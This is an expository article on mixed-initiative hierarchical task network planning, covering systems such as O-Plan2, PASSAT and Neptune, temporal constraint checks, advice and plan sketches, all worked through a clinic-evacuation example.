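# Hierarchical planning in which people choose how tasks are broken down

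## What does an operator decide when choosing a decomposition?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions to take and in what order. A hierarchical planner starts with a large task, such as evacuating a building, and replaces it with smaller tasks from a library of stored recipes. It then breaks those down in turn, until only steps that somebody can carry out directly remain. The best-known form is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, and *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* lists a long line of practical programs that use it, from NOAH in the 1970s to SHOP around the turn of the century. In some hierarchical planners, a person called the operator picks recipes, or rejects or overrides the program's picks, while the program tracks times, resources and preconditions.

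Suppose sixty people at a clinic must reach a port before a ship sails at 12:00, and the library has two methods for moving them. Method Road is to brief the drivers for 20 minutes and then drive for 90 minutes, which works only if the bridge on the route is open. It takes 110 minutes, so it must begin by 10:10. Method Air is to refuel for 30 minutes and then make five 25-minute flights of 12 people each. If a single aircraft makes all five flights, this takes 155 minutes, so it must begin by 9:25. An operator who picks Air at 9:00 settles much of the plan with that choice but leaves several other choices open.

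### One step of decomposition

"Move sixty people from the clinic to the port" is a compound task because nobody can execute it until someone breaks it into subtasks. "Drive to the port" is a primitive action, which people can execute directly and which has preconditions and effects. A method is a stored recipe for replacing one compound task with a set of subtasks. Methods are called templates in PASSAT, a planner for special operations forces, and cases in HICAP, an evacuation planner. Decomposition means applying a method to a compound task. A task network is a set of tasks and the ordering relations among them.

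*Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) formally defines a task network as a triple (T, ≺, α). T is a finite set of tasks, ≺ is a strict partial order that specifies which tasks must precede which, and α gives each task its name. The definition separates tasks from their names because a plan can contain the same action several times. Method Air, for example, has five tasks named "fly 12 people", and the planner has to keep them apart. A method is a pair (c, tn), where c is the name of a compound task and tn is the task network that replaces it.

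Suppose the current network (T₁, ≺₁, α₁) contains a task t whose name is c. To apply the method, the planner makes a fresh copy (T′, ≺′, α′) of tn, deletes t and puts the copy in its place. The new network has

T₂ = (T₁ \ {t}) ∪ T′

≺₂ = ≺₁ ∪ ≺′ ∪ {(x, y) : x ≺₁ t and y ∈ T′} ∪ {(y, x) : t ≺₁ x and y ∈ T′}

α₂ = α₁ ∪ α′

where the planner drops every pair and every label that mentions the deleted t. The last two sets in the second line carry the inheritance. Whatever had to come before t now has to come before every one of its subtasks, and whatever had to come after t now has to come after all of them.

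In a small network for the move, people assemble at the clinic (a), then move to the port (t), then board the ship (b), so a ≺ t ≺ b. Method Road replaces t with a briefing (p) and a drive (d), where p ≺ d. Both new tasks inherit t's place in the order, which gives a ≺ p ≺ d ≺ b. The ordering a ≺ p is unnecessary. It makes the drivers' briefing wait until all sixty people have assembled, although the two could happen at the same time, and this reduces the margin before sailing by twenty minutes. An operator who chooses "Road" from a menu that shows only its name accepts that ordering as well as the trucks.

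The planner repeats the step until every task in the network is primitive, and the resulting network must then be executable. In the formalism that Behnke and colleagues use, each primitive action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. Executing an action turns state s into (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts. A network is executable if at least one sequence of its actions respects ≺ and satisfies each action's preconditions when its turn comes. Driving has "bridge open" among its preconditions, deletes "people at clinic" and adds "people at port". If the bridge is closed and no other action can open it, no sequence works and Road fails.

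In this formalism, methods have no preconditions of their own, so a planner can apply Road and detect the closed bridge only when it checks whether the drive is possible. Other planners, such as SHOP, also attach conditions to methods and can exclude Road from the start. The formalism also doesn't represent time or fuel. Planners for real operations add constraints on time and resources, such as the 12:00 deadline.

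An HTN problem ordinarily specifies tasks to perform and no goal state to reach, so a plan can get everyone to the port and still not be a solution, which an operator may find odd. For example, sending thirty people by road and thirty by air would get everyone there within 110 minutes, since three flights after refuelling take 105, and would protect half the group against a closed bridge. But neither method produces this plan, so by the definition it is not a solution. Behnke and colleagues defend this strictness, arguing that the hierarchy holds rules about acceptable plans that appear in no precondition, and that a planner that ignored it would have to accept any executable sequence of actions.

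They do loosen the definition in one place, for the operator's sake. A solution may have more ordering constraints than its methods impose. Otherwise an operator could ask for one action to come before another, both orders being workable, and the planner would have to refuse, which they expect users to find extremely confusing. (Even checking such a request turns out to be computationally hard.)

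So the operator chooses from a list that other people wrote. Whoever wrote the library included only Road and Air, and either ruled out splitting the party or, more likely, never thought of it.

### The remaining choices

Choosing the method is one of four decisions that come up again and again as a hierarchical plan grows:

- which compound task to expand next;
- which method to apply to it;
- which resources to use, for instance which aircraft and which drivers;
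- what order to give tasks that the methods leave unordered, for instance which group of twelve flies first.

These decisions interact, and one can sometimes reverse another. With one aircraft, Air is 45 minutes slower than Road. With two aircraft refueled at the same time, the five flights fit into three rounds of 25 minutes, and Air takes 105 minutes, five minutes less than Road. An operator who chose Road because it was quicker was assuming there would be only one aircraft, which nobody had yet decided.

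The order in which tasks are expanded matters less if the program searches all the alternatives, because it can then reach the same plans whichever task it expands first. But the order still affects which plan it finds first. For example, if the program starts with a delivery of medicines and assigns the only aircraft to it, Air will look impossible by the time the operator gets to the sixty people. SHOP removes this choice by expanding tasks in the order in which people will execute them.

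A designer can give each of these decisions to the person, the program or both. *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* (Tate, 1994) describes a planner built at the University of Edinburgh under an American military research programme. It identifies four points at which either the person or the program can take the initiative, and gives each a normal setting.

| Decision | In the clinic example | Who normally takes it in O-Plan2 |
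|---|---|---|
| Setting the task, comparing options, granting authority | Get sixty people to the port by 12:00 | The person |
| What to work on next | Expand the move before the boarding | The program, by preset priorities; the person can override |
| What goes into the plan | Air, with this aircraft, the weakest patients first | Either |
| Working out detailed consequences | With one aircraft, refuelling must start by 9:25 | The program, with human help to speed it up |

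Methods, resources and ordering all fall in the third row, where the operator and the program share the decisions. O-Plan2 keeps an agenda of unsettled items in the plan, and either of them can take items from it. The operator may ask to step in, or the program may prompt the operator for a decision. If the open item is which aircraft to use, the operator can rank the candidates, shorten the list, or pick one. The program then works out the consequences for the rest of the plan and keeps the excluded aircraft as a separate alternative, so that the search loses no options. All this happens in a "what if" layer, which the operator can back out of. If the program prompts the operator for a decision and the operator declines, the program selects the aircraft itself.

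Tate wanted operators to be able to reorder the options for methods and orderings in the same way. His immediate target in February 1994 was more modest, and its only sophisticated part was the kind of resource choice just described. The paper describes a design but reports no trial with operators, so it is good evidence that a planner can divide the choices this finely but does not show which division works best.

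### Goals, means and approval

O-Plan2's architecture puts neither the person nor the program in charge, but the organisation using it still has to put somebody in charge. Tate distinguishes users by what they decide. One user assigns the task, which settles what the plan is for. Another, the planner user, ensures that a suitable plan is produced and may select among alternatives or restrict them along the way. Tate also wants authority to be granted explicitly, with permission to plan one phase of an operation to a given level of detail kept separate from permission to execute it. O-Plan2 supported only a simple form of this at the time.

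At the clinic, a health official might decide that the sixty people must reach the port by noon. A dispatcher then chooses Road or Air, and somebody else signs the finished plan. The program can catch only some of their mistakes. If the dispatcher picks Air at 9:40 with one aircraft, the program can use simple arithmetic to detect that the last group will arrive late, at 12:15. But if the official has named the wrong port, the plan is useless even if it meets every precondition and deadline.

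Approving a finished plan gives a person less control than it appears to. Someone who receives a plan of one refuelling and five flights can accept it or send it back, but the plan doesn't show that Road was available or why the planner didn't choose it. Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, a group of planning researchers and psychologists, add in *Help me make a dinner!* (2017) that complete plans can be complex enough to overwhelm reviewers. They prefer a planner that can also show unfinished plans, because the operator can then control how each one develops.

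Planning in which both the person and the program can make and change decisions is usually called mixed-initiative planning. The standard reference is a 1996 chapter by Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott. *An approach to visual interaction in mixed-initiative planning* (Pegram, St. Amant and Riedl, 1999) summarizes their requirements for effective collaboration: each participant works in the areas where it performs best, the two communicate through suitable representations, and they can acquire and transfer authority over planning tasks. The last requirement separates mixed-initiative planning from a fixed split in which the person types in a goal and the program returns an answer.

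Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens give a tighter definition in their paper on optimization systems in general, collected in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005). They require that person and program make different kinds of contributions, and that these interleave to produce a single solution. By that test, one yes or no at the end hardly counts, but a review does count if the reviewer sends the plan back with a new constraint and gets a revised plan in return.

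### Why the builders wanted people inside the process

The reasons for using the program were never much disputed. The editors note in the Ferguson and colleagues volume that large teams of experts planning by hand are slow, expensive and prone to error. Such teams also cope badly as operations grow. The argument for keeping the operator involved was that the program's model of the world is incomplete.

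Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens describe three ways the gaps arise. Modellers forget a feature until they see a "solution" that violates it, the formalism cannot express the feature, or the feature is so specific that writing down all its variants would be impractical. The researchers also suggest that every domain may contain something that nobody can model. A doctor at the clinic might know that two of the sixty have collapsed lungs and should not fly. If the library has no place for that fact, Air will pass every check the program makes.

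Preferences cause a different problem, because people often discover theirs only when they see a plan. McDermott gave the classic example in his report of a December 1993 meeting at Yale, which Tate reprints with a reply. An operator likes a finished schedule, except that it uses C-5As, the largest transport planes in the fleet, to carry rations. The program already penalizes this, but other penalties that the operator cannot see outweigh it. The operator removes the C-5As from that part of the schedule, which leaves the rations undelivered, and then reruns the scheduler to fill the gap.

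The result then depends on how the program treats the deletion. If it only raises the penalty for using C-5As, it may choose them again. If it bans them outright, the schedule may be worse than necessary without anyone noticing. Tate's answer was to let the operator open a new option, ban the C-5As only in that option, and have the program turn to other options if the ban proves unworkable. This keeps the experiment from doing damage, but the operator's underlying preference is still unstated.

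An operator may also have to answer for the plan. In an extreme case, Behnke and colleagues write in their 2017 paper that planning software should not make life-or-death decisions, as it might in military use. John Bresina, Ari Jónsson, Paul Morris and Kanna Rajan describe a more routine case in the workshop volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues. Human planners on NASA's Mars rover mission had to understand each day's plan, defend it before scientists and mission specialists, and sign off on its validity. Early tests with these users indicated that a plan the program had built all at once was too hard to analyse in the time they had. They preferred to build it up in small pieces they could follow.

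Accountability of this kind needs a plan that people can read, and advocates of HTN planning believed their approach had an advantage here. *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* argues that refining a plan through a hierarchy gives people and programs a shared, intelligible framework. The 2016 paper by Behnke and colleagues similarly argues that hierarchical models come naturally to people because they tend to solve problems from the top down. But the 2017 paper on dinner planning by Behnke and colleagues, who this time included psychologists, noted that the studies that found top-down planning had used abstract, well-defined puzzles. In realistic settings, people plan opportunistically, often from the bottom up, and revise as they go.

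That weakens the claim that a menu of methods matches the way operators think, though a hierarchy can still make a finished plan easier to explain. A dispatcher at the clinic may start in the middle of the plan because she is sure of only one thing, that the twelve weakest patients must be at the port by 11:00. If the planner's first step is a choice between Road and Air, she has no way to enter that requirement.

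## How does the planner respond to each choice?

PASSAT lets operators write their own subtasks, so the dispatcher who must get the twelve weakest patients to the port by 11:00 could enter that requirement. She could replace "move sixty people to the port" with two tasks, "get the twelve weakest there by 11:00" and "move the other forty-eight", and decide about trucks and aircraft later. SRI International, a research institute in California, built PASSAT in the early 2000s. Myers, Tyson and colleagues (2002), in *PASSAT*, call it a plan-authoring system. The operator writes the plan with the program's help, drawing on a library of methods that hold standard procedures and earlier plans. Myers and colleagues meant it for work where experts can write down a core of planning knowledge beforehand but the operator still needs a lot of control.

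In the project's final report, *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates*, Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) explain why control mattered so much to them. Planning software had had little success in commercial, military or space applications, and they thought a major reason was that it worked as a black box, turning a description of the domain and some goals into a finished plan. PASSAT instead responds to the operator one decision at a time.

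### The agenda

PASSAT, like O-Plan2, keeps an agenda of unsettled decisions, such as "choose an aircraft", separate from the activities in the plan, such as "refuel the aircraft". *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) describes three kinds of agenda entry: expand a task, instantiate a variable (give it a value), and resolve a constraint. The operator can filter the agenda by kind or completion, and sort it by kind, priority or age, or alphabetically.

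To expand a task, the operator can apply a stored method, write the subtasks by hand, sketch an outline for the program to complete, or drop the task. For example, the dispatcher can drop the drivers' briefing if they already know the route.

The program does the most work when the user applies a method. Suppose the stated purpose of the method Air is "move ?group from ?origin to ?destination", where question marks indicate variables. The program matches this against the task "move the sixty from the clinic to the port" and replaces the three variables with their values throughout the method. It then adds the method's subtasks and constraints to the plan. It also adds agenda entries for expanding the new subtasks, checking the new constraints and choosing any values still missing, such as which aircraft to use, and removes the entry for the original task.

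The program checks the new constraints straight away, removing the entries for those that hold and flagging the entries for those that fail. Some constraints have to wait. For example, nobody can tell whether the port's runway is long enough until somebody has picked an aircraft. A choice can also affect earlier entries. If applying a method fixes the value of a variable elsewhere in the plan, the program removes the entry for choosing that value and rechecks the constraints that involve the variable.

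When a value is missing, PASSAT shows the operator every candidate that satisfies the relevant constraints. Suppose the clinic can call on three aircraft: one with eight seats, one with twelve, and one with nineteen that needs a longer runway than the port has. Air needs twelve seats, so the list contains only the twelve-seater. The dispatcher can accept it, or veto it because she knows its pilot is ill. She can also type in the nineteen-seater, but she has to know it exists, since the list leaves it out. Typing it in overrides the runway constraint, and the program then rechecks whatever that choice affects.

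When the program has flagged a constraint, the operator can tell it to disregard that constraint. Myers and colleagues give three reasons why somebody might want to:

- The operator has newer information. The program lists the bridge as closed, but a driver has just crossed it.
- The constraint is too strict for the situation. A rule demands an escort for every convoy, and this road runs entirely through friendly territory.
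- The operator wants to explore a what-if. She ignores the closed bridge for a moment to see how much time Road would save.

If the operator has newer information, the constraint does hold and the program's facts are out of date. In a what-if, the bridge is still closed, and the plan will fail if anyone tries to carry it out. Yet the operator gives the program the same instruction in both cases. Myers and colleagues don't mention any record of the reason, which somebody who has to sign the plan later would want.

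### Methods as guidelines

PASSAT lets the dispatcher send thirty people by road and thirty by air, even though no stored method does so. Its designers treat a method as a guideline, so the operator may override its constraints, drop tasks from it or add extra ones. They argue that traditional planners restrict people to the solutions the library implies, which is unacceptable in domains where nobody can supply a correct and complete library, such as disaster relief, civilian evacuation and special operations.

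Because of this freedom, the program can miss rules that exist only in the hierarchy. Suppose Air includes a task for weighing the baggage because regulations require it, but no constraint mentions weight. If the dispatcher writes her own subtasks for the flights and forgets the weighing, the program can't detect the omission. Constraints of this kind enter a PASSAT plan along with its methods, so the program may have much less to check in a part written by hand.

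She can avoid most of this by writing only the new part herself. She splits the sixty into two groups by hand, then applies Road to one and Air to the other, and each method adds its usual tasks and constraints. In *Planning with Templates*, Dyer, Cross and colleagues (2005) argue more generally that stored procedures help to separate the familiar parts of a new problem, which the machine can handle, from the parts that need a person's attention.

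PASSAT also has an automatic mode that expands open tasks by standard HTN planning. The dispatcher could decide the split herself and leave the rest to the program. Any standing advice she had given would limit the program's choices as well as her own.

### How the program checks times

A program can often check a precondition by looking up a fact. Times are harder, because a limit on one activity passes along to the activities before and after it. Myers and colleagues don't specify how PASSAT does this, but planners have had a standard technique since Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set it out. They treat each moment that matters, such as the start of the drivers' briefing, as a variable called a time point. Constraints then limit the gap between two time points. As Hunsberger and Posenato (2021), in *Simple Temporal Networks*, explain, a single form is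 enough:

Y − X ≤ δ

where X and Y are time points and δ is a number. With it a planner can express earliest start times, deadlines, durations and the order of activities.

In the clinic example, suppose the move cannot start until the sixty people finish assembling at 9:30, and the ship still sails at 12:00. The dispatcher applies Road. The planner calculates forwards from 9:30 and finds that the 20-minute briefing can end no earlier than 9:50 and the 90-minute drive no earlier than 11:20. It then calculates backwards from 12:00 and finds that the drive must start by 10:30 and the briefing by 10:10. So the briefing can start between 9:30 and 10:10, the drive can start between 9:50 and 10:30, and the trucks will arrive between 11:20 and 12:00.

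Every further decision narrows these intervals. If the dispatcher fixes the start of the drive at 10:20, the arrival becomes 11:50 exactly, and the briefing must now start between 9:30 and 10:00. Dechter and colleagues proved something useful about this process. As long as the program updates the intervals after each choice, the operator can pick any time inside any interval, in whatever order she likes, and the remaining time points will still have values that work. (MAPGEN, the planning program for NASA's Mars rovers, used such limits when operators moved activities along a timeline.)

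With Air and one aircraft, the passes disagree. Working forwards, refuelling ends at 10:00 and the five flights end at 10:25, 10:50, 11:15, 11:40 and 12:05. Working backwards from 12:00, the first flight must leave by 9:55 and refuelling must start by 9:25. The start of refuelling therefore has to be no earlier than 9:30 and no later than 9:25, and no such time exists. Let X₀ stand for 9:00, S for the start of the move and E for the arrival of the last group. In minutes, the constraints are

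X₀ − S ≤ −30 (the move starts at 9:30 or later)

S − E ≤ −155 (Air takes at least 155 minutes)

E − X₀ ≤ 180 (the last group arrives by 12:00)

Adding the inequalities cancels all the time points on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −5, which is false because the plan is five minutes late. For Road, −110 replaces −155 and the sum is 0 ≤ 40, which is true and leaves a margin of 40 minutes.

Dechter and colleagues draw each time point as a dot and each inequality as an arrow labeled with its number. A chain of inequalities that cancels in this way forms a loop of arrows, and they show that a schedule exists exactly when no loop has a negative total. Programs can therefore use ordinary shortest-path algorithms to check for negative loops. Bui, Tyson and Yorke-Smith (2007), in *Efficient Message Passing and Propagation of Simple Temporal Constraints*, list repeated narrowing as the other traditional approach.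 Both approaches remain manageable as plans grow. Hunsberger and Posenato point to algorithms that recheck a network as new constraints arrive, which suits a planner that adds a few at every choice.

The technique requires each constraint to allow one continuous range, so it cannot directly handle "the move takes 110 minutes or 155 minutes". Dechter and colleagues introduce the problem with a man who either drives to work in 30 to 40 minutes or takes a bus for at least 60. A program can test each combination of options separately, but ten decisions with two options each give 1,024 combinations. When the dispatcher picks Road or Air, she settles one of these decisions, and the program can quickly check what is left. Sharing an aircraft adds more decisions, because flight A must go either before or after flight B, and somebody has to choose the order.

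The simple check also assumes the planner can choose any duration within a range. If the drive might take 90 to 140 minutes, a plan that works only at 90 still passes. Hunsberger and Posenato describe an extended kind of network for activities whose length nobody controls, such as a taxi ride.

### Five minutes late

In the clinic example, the dispatcher has chosen Air with one aircraft, and the program has flagged the noon deadline. PASSAT keeps that choice in the plan and lets her decide what to do about the flag.

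| Way of moving the sixty | Duration | Latest start | Arrival if started at 9:30 | Margin before 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 110 minutes | 10:10 | 11:20 | 40 minutes |
| Air, one aircraft | 155 minutes | 9:25 | 12:05 | 5 minutes late |
| Air, two aircraft | 105 minutes | 10:15 | 11:15 | 45 minutes |

The obvious fix is to go back and pick Road, if the bridge is open. If she would rather keep the patients off the road, she can change a resource instead, such as by adding a second aircraft. The last group then arrives at 11:15, and the program rechecks the deadline and removes the flag.

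Or she can override the noon deadline. Suppose the harbour master has told her that the ship can wait until 12:15. If she tells PASSAT to disregard the deadline, Air with one aircraft becomes acceptable. Changing the deadline to 12:15 would be safer, if she has the authority. Refuelling could then start no later than 9:40, and the program would keep checking. If it disregards the deadline altogether and refuelling later takes 40 minutes longer than expected, the last group arrives at 12:45 and no flag appears.

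A less obvious remedy is to refuel the aircraft earlier. The move starts at 9:30 because the sixty people are assembling until then, and every subtask of Air inherits that ordering, even refuelling, which doesn't require passengers. If the dispatcher writes these subtasks by hand and has the aircraft refuelled from 9:00, while people are still assembling, the flights can begin at 9:30 and end at 11:35. One aircraft is then enough for the ship to sail on time. The program flagged the deadline correctly, but the problem came from an ordering that nobody had meant to impose.

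A later SRI planner looks for repairs before the operator asks. In *Neptune*, Berry, Bulka and colleagues (2008) describe a system whose planner and scheduler keep working in the background while the operator inspects a plan. The system marks each task to show whether any way of developing it leads to a workable plan. In one example, two parts of a plan together overuse a fleet of satellites. For each task involved in the conflict, the program searches close to the expansion that created it until it finds a version without the conflict, perhaps by swapping in another method or using a different resource. The operator can preview the consequences of each repair before picking one, or leave the conflict unresolved. She can also continue along a path that the program has marked as a dead end.

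With Neptune, the dispatcher might have learned before choosing Air that it would be late. But Berry and colleagues acknowledged that their program did not yet scale to large domains, and they wanted experience with several real ones before claiming that the approach worked.

### Which decision comes next

Operators who control the planning have a long list of decisions to make. In *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring*, Wolverton (2004) warns that moving decisions from the program to the person can overwhelm the person, and offers two ways to rank pending decisions, both of which PASSAT includes.

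The commitment-based ranking gives priority to decisions that eliminate many later ones. At the clinic, the choice between Road and Air would probably come near the top, because picking Road eliminates every question about aircraft, refuelling and the order of flights. Choosing who reads out the names at boarding eliminates nothing and would come near the bottom. With this ranking, the operator makes the big structural choices early and the list shortens quickly. But those choices are also hard to reverse, and she makes them when she knows least about the rest of the plan.

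The experience-based ranking follows the order in which people made similar decisions in earlier planning sessions. If dispatchers usually arranged trucks first, the ranking puts trucks first. That order may reflect unwritten knowledge, such as that trucks are the hardest thing to find at short notice, but it may equally reflect habit. It also offers little guidance for an operation unlike any before it.

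Neither ranking, as Wolverton defines them, depends on how much time is left to decide. At 10:05, Road will work only if the dispatcher chooses it within five minutes, so that decision ought to be at the top of her list however many others it eliminates. The intervals from the time check include this deadline, so a planner could in principle rank by it too.

### The evidence on PASSAT

There appears to be no published test of whether PASSAT produced better plans or saved time. The 2003 overview by Myers and colleagues explains how the system works but reports no trial. A companion paper, *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003), sets out a formal framework for handling outlines that the library cannot complete. Wolverton's summary of the ranking work gives no results. The summary of the final report says that operators can develop plans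 "quickly" but gives no figures.

DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded PASSAT, measured success by adoption. In 1998 it began a programme called Active Templates to build planning tools, particularly for special operations. Dyer and colleagues report that nearly every prototype from the programme was developed further and that some entered operational use. They don't name PASSAT, and people may adopt a tool that doesn't improve their plans.

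SRI later measured something close to this with a different tool. In *SPRITE*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2023) tested a program that turns pieces of old plans into reusable templates for naval planning. Nine people, mostly new to the work, each built a simple plan and a complex plan by hand, then another of each with templates. The templates reduced planning time and mouse clicks, and a complex plan took no more effort with them than a simple one. People made errors only in the plans they built by hand.

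The participants, however, didn't have to decide how to do anything. They were novices, so the researchers gave them a written specification of each plan to enter. One plan was for a photograph of ships at sea. The picture was set for 16:00, and the ships would start manoeuvring an hour and three quarters earlier, after joining up an hour before that. The participants had to work out the start times (14:15 and 13:15) and type them in. So the study is decent evidence that stored recipes save clerical work and prevent slips in it, which was one of PASSAT's intended benefits, but no participant chose between rival methods or overrode a constraint.

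## How can an operator steer without picking every method?

Wolverton's rankings help an operator decide what to settle first, but they don't reduce the number of decisions. If the dispatcher had to empty six clinics and wanted no convoy on the road after dark, she would have to remember that rule every time she chose a method or a start time. It would be easier to state the rule once and have the program apply it everywhere.

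Karen Myers, first author of the PASSAT papers, worked on this problem through the 1990s. Some planning systems already let people choose methods and resources one at a time. But in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, a report on software for planning air campaigns, Myers (2000) judged such choices too fine-grained for most users, who wanted to influence plans at a more strategic level.

### Advice

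Advice is a standing instruction that limits which methods or resources the plan may use. Myers (1996), in *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, gave it a formal language and an HTN-style algorithm that is sound and complete. In other words, every plan the algorithm returns follows the advice, and it finds such a plan if one exists. She concentrated on advice about how to achieve goals. Myers (2000), in *Domain Metatheories*, gives two patterns for it:

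- Role advice has the form "use (or don't use) this object in this role for this activity". A role is the capacity in which a plan uses something, such as carrier or destination. One of her examples rules out layovers of more than 90 minutes on domestic flights.
- Method advice has the form "use (or don't use) this approach for this activity". For example, a traveller can tell the planner not to fly between cities less than 200 miles apart.

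The activity at the end of each pattern determines which tasks the instruction applies to. Another of her examples is an instruction to use three-star hotels on a holiday in Scotland, which does not affect hotels in Greece. The instruction applies to every task below the Scottish holiday in the hierarchy, so one sentence can govern a dozen bookings several levels down.

The program turns advice into constraints on the choices it makes while planning. If the dispatcher says "don't use air transport for moving patients", the program leaves out any method labelled "air" whenever it comes to a task that counts as moving patients. If she says "use only twelve-seaters for moving patients", the air methods stay available, but the program can choose only twelve-seaters as the aircraft for such a task.

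Myers and colleagues give two examples from special operations. "All landing zones should be < 1 mile from the hostage site" is role advice, and the program can apply it to each landing zone separately by removing distant fields from the list. "Don't use more than 3 landing zones" is harder to apply because no single zone violates it, so the program has to count the zones across the whole plan.

The two instructions can also conflict. Suppose eight helicopters have to land at the same time. Four small fields within a mile of the hostage site hold two helicopters each, and a larger field two miles away holds four. Three of the small fields hold only six helicopters, so no plan can follow both instructions. The 1996 algorithm treats advice as hard constraints, so the operator would get no plan.

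*Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) offers two alternatives. One is soft enforcement, in which the program prefers choices that fit the advice but disregards any advice that causes a conflict. For example, it might fill three small fields and then open a fourth for the two helicopters left over. This is fast, but the program may disregard more advice than necessary.

Her other method, local maxima search, tries different subsets of the advice and enforces each one strictly. It could find one plan that follows only the distance rule, using four small fields, and another that follows only the limit of three, using the large field and two small ones. Twelve instructions have 4,096 subsets, so the program may not have time to try them all, but its results improve the longer it runs.

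If the program only tries to keep as many instructions as possible, those two plans tie. Somebody still has to judge whether guarding a fourth landing zone is worse than a two-mile approach on foot, and in PASSAT that is the operator. When a step would violate advice, PASSAT notifies her and adds an entry to the agenda, whether she or the program proposed the step. She can drop the advice if necessary.

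Operators often want to give advice after they have seen a plan. In McDermott's example, the operator disliked using C-5As to carry rations. Myers explains that her planner at first had to regenerate the whole plan whenever the advice changed, and might lose parts the operator liked. A later version changes only what the new advice affects. If the operator ruled out C-5As for rations, the planner would look for other aircraft and leave the rest of the schedule alone.

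### Sketches

An operator needs a rule to give advice. A dispatcher who is sure of only one or two steps in the middle of the plan can instead give the program a sketch, an incomplete outline whose tasks can be at any level of the hierarchy and can contain blanks. *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (Myers, 1997) describes a planner that completes sketches in two stages, with a prototype for military crisis planning.

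Suppose the clinic's library also has a method called Medicine Run, which refuels the aircraft and flies medicines to a village. Another method, Evacuate, has people assemble, move to the port and board the ship. The dispatcher enters two lines:

- refuel the aircraft
- move (blank) to the port

In the first stage, the program infers which goals she might have in mind. This is abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to what would explain it. A planner normally works down from a task to its subtasks, but here it works up from subtasks to tasks. "Move to the port" belongs to Evacuate. Refuelling belongs to both Air and Medicine Run. So she may want only to evacuate the clinic, with the refuelling as part of Air, or she may also want to deliver medicines.

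In the second stage, the program works back down from each set of goals and keeps only plans that contain both of her lines. If evacuation is the only goal, it must choose Air, because Road doesn't include refuelling. It then fills the blank with the sixty people and adds the five flights. If she also wants to deliver medicines, Medicine Run accounts for the refuelling, and the sixty people can go by road.

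PASSAT shows the operator the possible expansions and lets her choose. Each expansion commits her only to what the sketch implies, and any tasks still open go onto the agenda.

Suppose she adds a third line, "brief the drivers", because she wants trucks to take half the people and the aircraft the other half. Only the Road method includes a briefing, and the planner can apply only one method to the move. The only legal completion therefore sends all sixty people by road and the aircraft off with medicines, which follows her sketch exactly but isn't the plan she wanted.

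If the clinic has no medicines left to send, and Medicine Run requires some, even that completion disappears. The 1997 work assumed that every sketch had at least one legal completion. Myers and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2003 framework and dealt with two classes of problem. A violated applicability condition means that a method fits the sketch but its conditions don't hold. An extraneous action is a sketched step that has no place in the plan. The dispatcher's three lines can produce both:

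| Possible reading of the sketch | Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes by air | Extraneous action: briefing the drivers | Drop the briefing |
| Everyone goes by road | Extraneous action: refuelling | Drop the refuelling |
| Everyone goes by road and the aircraft delivers medicines | Violated condition: no medicines in stock | Disregard the condition, for instance because a delivery has just arrived |

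PASSAT identifies the problems and possible repairs, and the operator decides which repairs to accept. Finding out whether a sketch has any legal completion can be computationally hard.

None of the repairs in the table produces the plan she intended, because no stored method splits the group. PASSAT lets her split the move by hand, so that the plan can include both the briefing and the refuelling. But she has to recognize that the problem is in the library, because the program reports it as a fault in her sketch.

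### Plans that differ in kind

A planner can follow the advice "Don't fly" only if somebody has labelled the methods that involve flying. Myers calls a set of such labels a domain metatheory. It uses roles, features and measures to describe methods in terms an operator might care about. A feature is an attribute that distinguishes one method from others for the same task, such as air, land or water. Unlike a precondition, a feature doesn't by itself restrict when the planner may use a method. A measure ranks features, or individual things such as hotels, by a criterion like cost or comfort.

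A military library might label its methods as fast, risky or covert, but Myers worked out her example for holidays. Two of its categories look like this, each running from lowest to highest:

| Category | Affordability | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Hotel, motel, camp | Camp, motel, hotel |
| Land transport | Limousine, train, car, taxi, shuttle, bus | Bus, shuttle, taxi, train, car, limousine |

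The labels help an operator who doesn't yet know what she wants. Myers points out that in air campaigns and travel, finding a plan is easy but understanding the range of options is hard. A planner can make different plans by choosing at random, but the differences may be trivial. For example, two holiday plans might differ only in which of two similar motels they use.

Her alternative is to bias each plan towards a different part of the rankings. To make two plans, the program divides each ranking into a low half and a high half. It might then aim one plan at high affordability and low comfort, which would favour camping and buses, and the other at low affordability and high comfort, which would favour hotels and limousines. The traveller can also restrict the range, for example by insisting on flying and asking for variety only in cost and time.

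A bias orders the options without removing any. Suppose a traveller asks for both high affordability and high comfort. No form of land transport is in the upper half of both rankings, so a strict rule would rule out every option. The car and the taxi each miss by one place, and a planner using a bias can try them early.

Myers reports that in experiments she ran with T. J. Lee, the technique reliably produced plans with meaningful differences. But those differences depend on the labels. If nobody has ranked the methods by risk, the program can't deliberately offer a safe plan and a dangerous one. Myers had also hoped to let air commanders ask for three ways of breaching enemy air defences that traded risk against resources, but the programme that funded the work ended before she could build this feature.

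The same labels could help people compare two finished plans. In 2000, Myers proposed that a program should report differences in methods and roles, for example that one holiday uses hotels and the other involves camping. It could also summarize a single plan, noting that all its accommodation ranks high on affordability. This was only a proposal at the time, and she later wrote a separate paper on it for the 2005 workshop volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues. Someone who has to sign off a clinic's evacuation could learn from a comparison such as "Plan 1 uses Road, Plan 2 uses Air" that there was an alternative, which they couldn't learn from one finished plan.

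### Preferences with numbers

With advice, an operator can state what a plan must or must not contain, but not how much they would give up to get it. In *HTN Planning with Quantitative Preferences via Heuristic Search*, Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith let users express this in numbers. They extended PDDL3, a version of the standard language for describing planning problems, so that users can state preferences for certain tasks or methods. For example, a traveller might prefer to fly between cities, or to pay for a rental car with a card that covers collisions and for a flight with one that earns points.

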